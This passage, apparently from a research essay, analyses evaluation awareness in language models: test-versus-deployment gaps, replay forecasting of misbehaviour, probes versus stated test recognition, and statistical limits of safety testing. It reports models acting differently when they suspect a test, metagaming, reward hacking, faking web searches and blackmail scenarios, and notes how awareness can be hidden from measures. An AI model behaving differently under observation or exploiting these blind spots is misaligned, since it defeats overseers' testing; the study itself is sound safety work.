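Hsu and Arnesen matched decisions rather than whole tasks. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance on the test and on "production decisions that test a comparable distinction". In an invented example, a test includes a script with a comment saying never to run it on the live database. A comparable real decision might come when a user's agent finds a note in a settings file asking people not to change a value without approval. The projects and the stakes differ, but in both cases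 the agent can either follow the written instruction or go ahead anyway.

Success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, depending on the model. The models stated that they recognised a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The gap in success is between the two settings, and each setting includes runs with and without stated recognition, so Infobae's conclusion that the models seemed less safe when they knew about the test is slightly too strong.

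If each model had been equally likely to do better in either setting, the chance of all six agreeing would have been about 3%. But models from one company probably share much of their training, so their results are not independent evidence. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the matching is approximate and that having only six models limits the conclusions.

The approximate matching matters more. Test designers usually choose warnings that an agent will be tempted to ignore, while many warnings in real projects are easy to respect. Designers also decide in advance what counts as respecting the warning, whereas in a real session somebody has to work out afterwards what the user would have wanted. Either difference could make a model behave differently in tests and in real use, even if it never thinks about being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* uses the term "eval-deployment mismatch" for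 cases where a model believes a test is real but still acts differently in deployment because the test doesn't represent the deployment setting accurately.

A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to do to explain the gap alone. Suppose recognising a test lowers success by δ points, and nothing else differs between the settings. If a model recognises a test in a share t of the test runs and suspects one in a share s of the real runs, then

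gap = (t − s) · δ

Given the published ranges, t − s is at most 83.7% − 4.6% = 79.1%, so the largest gap, 37.4 points, would require a δ of at least 47 points. Even if the model with that gap silently recognised all the remaining test runs, δ would have to be at least 39 points. It seems more likely that other differences between the settings contributed, though recognition could conceivably have an effect that large.

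### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen's own explanation is based on what the model thinks the test is for. The model succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall. It succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. A well-behaved agent ignores those instructions and continues with the user's task. But to respect a genuine warning, an agent has to let text in a file interrupt the task. A model that mistakes the warning for an attack may ignore it because it is trying to be safe.

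These figures come from sorting runs by what the model wrote, so something else could explain the difference. For instance, an oddly worded warning might both look more like an attack and be easier to dismiss. Even runs with a correct guess may have succeeded less often than runs in real use. If the six models count equally in the 46.1%, their average success rate in real use was between about 61% and 79%. Runs with a correct guess would match that rate only if it is near the bottom of the range.

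The intervention is better evidence that beliefs about purpose affect behaviour. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success, but naming a correct purpose raised success substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps, as one would expect if wrong guesses lowered their scores.

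However, telling the agent the correct purpose comes close to telling it what to do. "This evaluation measures whether you respect warnings" is a strong hint to respect the next warning. The intervention shows that a stated purpose can change behaviour considerably, but an agent may give less weight to a purpose it has only guessed.

The plain statement's lack of effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these models already recognised most of the test runs as tests. Suppose recognition lowers success by 20 points and a model recognises 90% of the runs without help, sometimes without saying so. Telling it about the evaluation can then change its belief in only the remaining 10% of runs, which lowers overall success by 2 points. Hsu and Arnesen may well be right that awareness "does not necessarily lead to" a change in behaviour, but this experiment would have had difficulty detecting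 a change that small.

### Why a yes-or-no label leaves too much out

A label of L = 1 treats all recognised tests alike. To see what this hides, take two imaginary models that always recognise the test and always guess one of the two purposes. Both succeed in 61.3% of runs when they guess correctly and 22.8% when they suspect prompt injection. One guesses correctly in 80% of runs and the other in 20%. Their success rates are

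0.8 × 61.3% + 0.2 × 22.8% ≈ 54%

0.2 × 61.3% + 0.8 × 22.8% ≈ 31%

The models behave identically under each guess, and every run has the same label, but one model looks much safer than the other. The misbehaviour rate in recognised tests, r₁, is therefore an average that depends on which purposes a model suspects. It can change between versions of a test even if the model recognises each version equally often.

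In Zhuang and Aranguri's runs of Qwen3-32B, compliance also depended on what the model suspected was being tested. Whichever steering they applied, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model remarked on a test of its abilities than when it remarked on a test of its safety limits. Steering usually treats awareness as a single quantity to suppress, but an intervention that removed mainly the suspicions about safety limits would leave aware runs that were more compliant on average, even if nothing else had changed.

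### Suspicion during real work

The Codex sessions also show that models in real use don't always believe they are deployed. Models stated a suspicion of being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs, compared with 0.76% in OpenAI's baseline of internal coding sessions. The models and the judges' instructions may differ, but the choice of cases probably explains part of the gap. Hsu and Arnesen looked at moments when an agent meets a warning or an obstacle, which are more likely than routine coding to make a model wonder whether it is being tested. Models may rarely mistake real work for a test in general traffic but still do so fairly often in the situations that safety tests imitate.

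The success rate in real use is therefore a mixture too. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of real runs and suspects a test in 23.5% of them, and that its success in those suspicious runs is only 46.1%. Its success rate in the other real runs would then be

(70% − 0.235 × 46.1%) / 0.765 ≈ 77%

The 70% figure would be too pessimistic as an estimate of how the model behaves when it believes its work is real. But a developer who wants to predict what will happen after release should use the 70%, because the runs in which the model suspects a test are part of real use and affect real users.

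The test can still help to compare models, since OpenAI reports that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use. But the gap between test and real-use success varies so much that a lower-scoring model could do better in real use. For example, a model that scored 50% with a gap of 10.2 points would succeed in about 60% of real cases, while one that scored 40% with a gap of 37.4 points would succeed in about 77%. OpenAI also associates the gap with frequent metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight), so a ranking is less trustworthy when the models differ in how much they do this.

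### Replaying real conversations

Tests of a model can be compared with its own real use only after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for predicting before release how a model will behave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model and have the new model continue them.

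OpenAI's researchers pick a user message at random from recent traffic and delete everything after it in the conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and judge models with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate in real use. After release, the researchers apply the same judges to real traffic and compare the measured rate with the forecast.

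The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply most directly to the remaining traffic.

For hateful content, for example, the replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 25.1 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 39.0, up from 17.8 for GPT-5.2. The replay correctly predicted an increase but underestimated the rate by a factor of about 1.6.

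This approach doesn't require anyone to decide what the model believed in each run. If the model sees what it would see in real use, it should believe the replay is real about as often as it believes real conversations are. The result therefore includes about as much suspicion as is normal in deployment.

To check this, the researchers compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with its replays and with conventional tests. For the first column of the table, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation. The other two columns show what a monitor found in the model's reasoning. Scheming tests look for covert misbehaviour, and reward-hacking tests give a model a chance to game its grading.

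| Material | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |

The replays are much closer to real use than any of the tests. The first column measures how recognisable a transcript is to another reader, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.2 believed during the conversation. The classifier relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved schoolwork or users casually trying out the model.

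This check is limited because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the previous replies. It might notice that the replies attributed to it don't sound like its own, and we can't tell from the GPT-5.2 figures how often that happens.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Repeating the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation if those rates had changed little.

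Williams and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-5.4, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of them, and its overall score was no better than that of the simple forecast. They had registered the opposite prediction in advance and report that the data did not support it. (They had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the real outcomes.)

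The replay beat the simple forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change, so developers can't choose the better forecast case by case.

The replay method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these large changes across all the models and kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. On the 13 large changes that both methods covered, the replay got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven.

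The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations therefore seem to be a smaller problem than an unrealistic environment.

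Outside researchers can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Williams and colleagues had the new models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them. The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI points out that people now use AI quite differently than they did in those older conversations, which may therefore not bring out the same failures.

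### The problem of simulated tools

Most of these forecasts concern a single reply in a chat. Coding agents are harder to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result may depend on files, servers or other people's work. The new model may also take actions the old one never tried, so the records don't contain their results. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

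Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' replies. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. They tried this on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had begun. GPT-5.4 was then shown the real and simulated continuations and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these resources, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

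This is a strong result for the simulator, but it depends on the judge. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the instructions for both, so another judge might notice flaws that this one missed. GPT-5.5 was also newer than the judge and might have been harder to fool. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool replies can reveal a replay as artificial even when the task came from real use, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The simulator may therefore need improvement for later models.

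Replay also can't supply the rare high-stakes cases that real traffic lacks, so it mainly estimates how models behave in ordinary work when they believe they are deployed. For such work, it could fix the weakest part of Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. Researchers could cut real Codex sessions just before the agent meets a warning and have a model continue them with and without a line saying that this is an evaluation, which would keep the task and the warning the same in both conditions. Models also say they suspect an evaluation in fewer than a quarter of such sessions, so the line would have much more room to change what they believe.

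## Why the measures disagree and whether they measure belief

Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with written remarks about testing, prompt by prompt, in six open-weight models. At the best layer, each model's probe separated test prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, but among the test prompts, its score barely predicted which ones would lead the model to mention a test. If both measures reflect recognition, the prompts with the most test-like scores should also draw the most remarks.

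### Probe and judge on the same prompts

The test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure models to say something false. In one, the model plays a supermarket manager whose boss wants to mislead customers about the reason for the store's closure. Each model answered 1,000 prompts three times, and the judge model scored every output from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and nearly all the others scored 1, the grade for weak or ambiguous signs.

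The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the judge's score and the probe's score at the end of the prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score always rises when the other rises, −1 would mean that it always falls when the other rises, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. The correlation was between −0.19 and 0.19 at every layer of every model.

In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation with the remarks was lower than the highest from a set of random directions. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the baseline takes the best of ten random directions at each layer, while the probe is a single direction. Random directions may also predict remarks by separating types of prompt. MASK mixes six types, and all four published examples of ambiguous remarks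 come from the type in which somebody asks the model to confirm an earlier answer. If the remarks cluster there, any direction that separates that type from the rest will correlate with them.

Steering along the probe direction changed what the models wrote. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the judge's average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and at some settings returned nothing. But at full strength, the added vector is as long as an average activation, and natural differences between MASK prompts along the same direction are presumably much smaller. The random-direction controls covered only the classification and correlation results. Without one for steering, it remains possible that steering simply made the models write about evaluators, since the direction comes from prompts that mention them.

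Nayan and colleagues found similar disagreement among measures when comparing whole models. They compared six measures across about three dozen models, and only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. A model's skill at classifying transcripts correlated at −0.11 with its probe score. With so few models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. In the one significant pair, models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when a harmful request came with a different framing, such as "this is a real situation".

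### The same comparison during training

Heidari and colleagues repeated their measurements on four published stages of the two Olmo models. The table shows the share of outputs with any sign of stated recognition.

| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised training | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
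| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models' activations already separated tests from real prompts. The separation improved with supervised training and then levelled off. After that, the probe direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between any two later stages (1 means identical directions). Yet the 32B model's remarks became much more common in the final stage.

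In two other studies of OLMo 3, stated recognition also rose during reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues found that stated recognition on two sets of harmful requests was similar after supervised and preference training, but substantially higher after reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj and Kirk report that stated recognition roughly doubled after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which was the only difference between the two versions of the 32B model they compared.

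Heidari and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the effect of steering grows at every stage of training. Their detailed results show this for the 7B model, but the 32B model responded most strongly before any of the later training.

### Too few remarks

Rare remarks can't correlate strongly with anything. Suppose a share p of outputs contains a remark, and the probe predicts those outputs with an AUROC of A. If every remark counts the same, the rank correlation is

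ρ = (2A − 1) · √(3p(1 − p))

Even a perfect predictor, with A = 1, only reaches the square root. The table gives this ceiling for each model.

| Model | Outputs with any sign of recognition | Outputs with clear recognition (2 or 3) | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.10% | 0.13% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.43% | 0.17% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.27% | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.23% | 0.20% | 0.31 |
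| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07 |

By this formula, Qwen3-32B's low correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for predicting remarks, which is about as high as many of these probes score when separating tests from real use. The best random direction's correlation of 0.134 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67. So the low correlations are weak evidence that the two measures disagree, and the small advantage over random directions is better evidence. Nemotron had about five positive outputs in 3,000, too few for the comparison to show anything.

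If rarity were the main problem, agreement should improve when the second measure's scores vary more. Heidari and colleagues tried a looser judge that scored outputs from 0 to 100 without being told to choose the lower score when in doubt. It found signs of awareness in 57% to 67% of outputs from the later Olmo stages. The ceiling on the correlation with the probe is above 0.8 at those rates, but the observed correlation never exceeded 0.17.

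This rules out rarity as the explanation for the looser judge, but that judge mostly measured something other than evaluation awareness. The researchers read 80 outputs that the looser judge had scored 75 or higher and the strict judge had scored 0. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others discussed the assigned role, such as how the supermarket manager should answer. The two judges' agreement beyond chance on whether an output showed any awareness was at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers did not check either judge against human readers.

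A better test would compare the probe score with the probability that the model writes a sentence recognizing that it is being evaluated, whether or not it does so in a particular run. *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) estimates this probability. According to Heidari and colleagues, the estimate separates tests from real use with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than counting remarks, and the signal is present before any reasoning. If the probe score predicted this probability well, the rarity of the remarks would explain much of the apparent disagreement.

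The two measures may also be weakly related because all 1,000 prompts were tests. If the model took nearly all of them for tests, or nearly all of them for real, its belief would vary little from prompt to prompt, so neither measure would have much variation to track.

### Different moments

A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't detect a suspicion that arises halfway through the reasoning. If timing explains the disagreement between the probe and the model's remarks about being evaluated, the two measures should agree better when the probe reads a point closer to the remark.

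Heidari and colleagues found no such improvement when they read the last token of the response instead. When they averaged the probe score over the whole response and used the looser judge, the correlation peaked at 0.16. These readings could miss a brief suspicion, since averaging over hundreds of tokens dilutes it. Reading the activations just before each remark, and at matching points in runs without one, would test the explanation more directly. The researchers also stopped these outputs at 1,024 tokens, so the judge's input excluded any later remark.

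Timing can't explain everything, because Anthropic's activation reader sometimes showed no recognition right next to a sentence in which Claude mentioned a test.

### Different targets

The measures may also track different things. Qwen3-32B made one of the remarks that Heidari and colleagues' strict judge scored as 1 while playing a football team's spokesman. A reporter asks whether the spokesman is sure, and the model reasons that the questioner is probably sceptical or testing its confidence. Suspicion about a reporter inside the story needn't involve suspicion that the story is a test, so a probe for belief about being evaluated should not respond to it.

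Probes have the opposite weakness, because they react to a prompt's layout regardless of why someone wrote it. When Devbunova had real user prompts rewritten as multiple-choice questions, some rewrites accidentally included answers. The standard probe labelled 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests. With the answers removed, it labelled 94% to 95% as tests, apparently because the prompts looked more like blank exam questions.

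The models' own answers can depend on format too. In Nayan and colleagues' study, Gemma2-9B-Instruct classified ordinary transcripts with an AUROC of 0.676, but its AUROC fell to 0.508, close to chance, on Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and setting separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

If the measures disagree because they have different targets, those with the same target should agree. The model trained to mark tests with § showed this pattern. Its marks correlated with remarks that a question looked like a test, but not with remarks that the user was testing the model. Researchers could look for the same pattern elsewhere by sorting remarks by whether the suspicion is about format, an artificial story or the tester's intent, then correlating each kind with the probe's scores.

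### Unused signals and missing words

A probe may detect a real distinction in the activations that has no influence on what the model writes. The probe that remained accurate on Nayan and colleagues' altered prompts may be an example. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy on such prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, so the model did not make good use of whatever the probe detected when it answered.

Researchers could test whether the model uses the signal a probe detects by taking two similar prompts, one that usually leads the model to remark that it is being tested and one that usually doesn't, and swapping only the part of their activations that lies along the probe direction. If the swap doesn't change which prompt draws the remark, the model probably isn't using that direction to produce it. Unlike the steering above, the swap keeps the change within the range that occurs naturally between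 prompts.

Feng and colleagues found some evidence that a model's remarks about being tested and its probe scores depend partly on the same mechanism. When they applied their neuron intervention to 262 passages in which QwQ-32B mentions a test, a test-recognition probe's score fell even though the text stayed the same. They note that the drop shows weaker awareness only if the probe measures awareness and the model represents awareness along a single direction.

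Training can also make a model less likely to say it is being tested without making it less able to recognise a test. The later version of the model would then mention being tested less often, while its internal signals and any difference in behaviour between tests and real use stayed the same.

After preference training, Olmo3-7B showed this pattern faintly, mentioning tests less often while its probe direction barely changed. This is weak evidence, because such remarks became slightly more common in the 32B model, and a stable direction doesn't show how often the model recognises a test. The cause is also unclear. A reader who replied to Bharadwaj and Kirk argued that preference training should have increased such remarks if the preferred answers in the training data mention tests more often than the rejected ones. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce evaluation awareness may only make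 it harder to see.

### Why a good probe can miss belief

Even measures that agree perfectly might measure something other than belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined this problem for beliefs about plain facts. They rebuilt an earlier method that trains a probe, a small neural network, on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated statements, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding other negated sentences to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%.

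They conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences. Researchers need training sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and such sentences also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. Prompts with a clear "test" label have a similar problem, because they also tend to have a fixed layout and a definite right answer.

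A second method used no labels. It required only that a statement and its negation get scores that add up to about 1 and lie far apart. The resulting probes met both conditions but were right just 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to spot the negation. Logical consistency can't single out a belief, because for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not both) = 1

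A probe for the combination of "this is a test" and "this looks like an exam" would be perfectly consistent, but it would miss every test that looks like an ordinary conversation.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the finding about negation. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the model than on the probe, and it examines models of increasing ability. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is far too low a threshold for labelling individual cases.

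More recent work on lie detection supports the original caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, after verifying those beliefs in the models' reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the reasoning still averaged 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

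None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Whether a model tracks a particular fact is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether tracking it helps the model. Knowing what a grader will score highly can help a model earn reward during reinforcement learning, so it would not be surprising if models learned to track whether they are being tested.

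### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a signal to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the signal is mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and doesn't change when only the wording does. Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects. Use means that it affects what the model writes in the way a belief would. These requirements need some adapting here, because they were meant for a general signal of whether statements are true, and the question here is whether a signal represents one statement, "I am being tested".

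**Accuracy.** Herrmann and Levinstein compare measuring a model's beliefs to interpreting an unknown language, where one starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. For test awareness, the obvious cases are prompts that openly announce a test and passages in which the model has just said it is in one. Anthropic's activation reader does poorly by this standard, since it missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which Mythos Preview mentioned a test. An explicit remark by the model is a more accurate sign, but a model that makes no such remark may still believe it is being tested.

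Outside such obvious cases, a probe for belief should not be trained to identify the true setting. Another philosopher, Jacqueline Harding, requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, and a realistic safety test is designed to make the model wrongly believe it is not being tested. Training a probe on where prompts came from pushes it to label even the tests that fool the model as "believes test", when those are the cases the tester needs to find.

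**Coherence.** An exam layout is real evidence of a test, so a label that changes with the layout isn't necessarily incoherent. A fairer check is to state the same fact about the situation in different words and see whether the label changes. Many probes contrast "evaluation" with "deployment", but the model trained to use § reacted far more to a denial of evaluation than to a mention of deployment, so the choice of contrast matters.

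If a tool describes activations in English, researchers can check whether a sign that the model recognizes a test recurs at neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.6 did not require recurrence and flagged a transcript on the basis of a single description. Stated recognition is also often unstable. For example, a model may mention a possible test and then reason as if the situation were real. That could be incoherence or a change of mind, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be within a conversation.

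**Uniformity.** If a direction flips with the subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different way of reading the signal. The averaged probe score for Nemotron fails by that standard, because its order on MASK was the reverse of its order on the benchmarks used to set the threshold. Tools that produce words look more uniform, but the Jacobian Lens results depended heavily on which words the researchers looked for. Written remarks also need interpretation, as the two judges' disagreement shows. Better methods may improve uniformity, since the requirement is partly about what researchers can read reliably. A signal that moved predictably between layers could still satisfy it.

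For a safety test, the most important requirement is that the model uses the measured signal, meaning that the signal affects its behavior. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that probes trained on true and false statements produced signals that predicted whether a model would retract its own wrong answer. This is encouraging evidence about factual beliefs, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the signal, because something else could cause both the signal and the retraction.

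Interventions provide better evidence, and both probe directions and the words found by the lens have passed some of these tests. However, a belief should affect behaviour differently depending on the model's goal. A quiz could have two versions, one in which a high score prevents the model's deployment and one in which a low score does. If the model's goal is to be deployed, strengthening its belief that the result counts should lower its score in the first version and raise it in the second. An intervention that lowered both scores would more likely be damaging the model's abilities than strengthening this belief.

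A written remark can pass the test of use in a different way, because it becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the answer. But deleting remarks often changes the behaviour little, so a remark is often at most a report of whatever causes the behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model's direct answers about its beliefs come from examining its internal state, since training only requires the answers to be reasonable.

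### A useful label that isn't a belief

One reply is that researchers don't need to settle whether a language model really believes things. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) says that a model's apparent beliefs are hard to separate from common opinion, but that its results are valuable regardless of whose beliefs they are. Herrmann and Levinstein also apply a practical standard, asking whether a signal can "fruitfully play the role of belief". A safety tester could likewise accept any label that is useful for testing.

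Whether this reply works depends on what the measure is used for. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. These forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his original tips. They are useful for predicting prices but misleading for predicting what the uncle will buy.

A probe that detects artificial-looking prompts can help developers find and rewrite unconvincing tests, whatever the model believes about them. To estimate how a model behaves when it takes a situation for real, developers need a probe whose label follows whatever state the model's behaviour depends on. That state need not count as a belief in any richer sense than that.

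## Can test cases labelled "believes deployment" stand in for real use?

Suppose a developer had a perfect measure of what a model believes about its situation, so that every label L matched the belief B. Wrong labels cause further problems. The developer could set aside the tests that the model recognised as tests, measure how often it misbehaved in the rest, and use that rate to estimate R₀, the misbehaviour rate across real tasks if the model believed it was deployed.

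The best argument for this method is that a model's only information about its true setting comes from its input. If a test and a real job set the same task, and the model's belief that the setting is real is equally strong in both, it is hard to see why its behavior would differ. The method also doesn't intervene on the model's belief, as steering does. It takes little extra work, because developers already have the transcripts.

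Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, since nobody assigned the drug at random. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, list assumptions that are sufficient to solve it. Applied to safety tests, they become three conditions:

- Overlap: the tests that the model takes for real include every type of task that matters in real use. Epidemiologists call this positivity.
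- No selection within a type: among tests of one type, whether the model takes a test for real is unrelated to how it would behave if it did.
- Same effect: believing "deployment" in a test affects behaviour in the same way as believing it in deployment.

### Reweighting by type of task

Even when all three conditions hold, the raw misbehaviour rate in the labelled cases can be wrong, because those cases may contain a different mix of tasks from real use. The correction is to work out the rate for each type and then average the rates using the real mix:

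R₀ = Σₓ p(x) · r₀(x)

Here p(x) is the share of real use that consists of tasks of type x, and r₀(x) is the misbehaviour rate in tests of that type with L = 0.

For example, suppose that a model under perceived deployment misbehaves in 1% of chat tasks and 9% of agentic tasks. Chat makes up 90% of the labelled cases but only half of real use. Then

raw average = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%

reweighted average = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%

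The raw figure understates the problem by almost a factor of three, although every label is correct.

The mix of tasks does differ in practice. In the collection behind *EvalDetectBench*, 315 of the 413 evaluation transcripts are chats (76%), compared with 188 of the 333 deployment transcripts (56%). With the same two misbehaviour rates, the overall rate would be 2.9% for the evaluation mix and 4.5% for the deployment mix. Researchers chose both sets, so neither shows the mix in real use.

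Reweighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. In the example, each agentic case counts five times as much as it would unweighted. Suppose the developer has only ten agentic cases and the true rate of misbehaviour in such cases is 9%. There is then a 39% chance that none of the ten shows misbehaviour, which would make the reweighted estimate about 0.5%. *Incremental causal effects* (2021), a review of causal methods, warns that such near-failures of overlap can have disastrous effects on estimates.

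### When a type of task has no cases

If the model never takes an agentic test for real, the data contain no information about r₀ for agentic tasks. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so R₀ could be anything from

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.5%

to

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%

More chat cases would make the 1% more precise but would leave the range just as wide.

A group can be empty by chance or because no one could ever be in it. Zivich and colleagues call the first a stochastic violation of positivity and the second a deterministic one. In their made-up sample, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics received a treatment. Such people might always receive it, or each might have a 1% chance of not receiving it. In the second case, all 15 would still receive it 86% of the time, so we can't tell from the sample alone which is true. We also need to know why people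 do or don't get the treatment.

The same applies to a blackmail test that a model has recognised as a test in all 15 runs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives a formula for rare triggers. By that formula, if the model takes the scenario for real in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model never takes the scenario for real, more runs will not produce such a case.

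Srivastava also proves how large the resulting error can be. Consider a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden state that occurs in a share ε of tests and a share δ of real cases. Perceived deployment could be such a state. Now imagine two models that behave identically outside this state, while inside it only one of them misbehaves more often, by Δ percentage points. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of m tests triggers the state. The two models then look the same to the tester, and no single estimate can be right for both. For at least one of them, the expected error is at least

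(δ · Δ / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 1,000 tests, ε = 0.01%, δ = 95% and Δ = 20 points, this comes to about 4.3 percentage points, however the tester analyses the outputs. That figure is a worst case, because two real models would seldom match so exactly outside the hidden state, and developers have other evidence, such as how they trained the model.

### What trimming and bounds can rescue

One response to an empty group is trimming, which means dropping the task types without overlap and reporting a rate for the rest. In the example this gives 1%, which is correct for chat. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes this and similar remedies as trading the original question for one that the data can answer.

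Dropping tasks is reasonable if they don't matter much. In a safety test they usually do, because the model is most likely to recognise as tests the dangerous scenarios that the developer wrote the suite to examine. The trimmed result could still be useful if the developer published it as "1% in chat, unknown in agentic work", but quoting the 1% as the rate for the whole model would be misleading.

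Bounds answer the original question with a range, whose width equals the share of real use that the missing types account for. If they make up 0.1% of real tasks, and the model misbehaves in 1% of the rest, R₀ is between about 1.0% and 1.1%. Even a range this narrow can leave expected harm very uncertain, because R₀ counts one act of blackmail the same as one misleading summary. Suppose each misbehaviour in the missing tasks does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Expected harm per task, measured in ordinary misbehaviours, is then between about 0.01 and 1.01, a hundredfold range.

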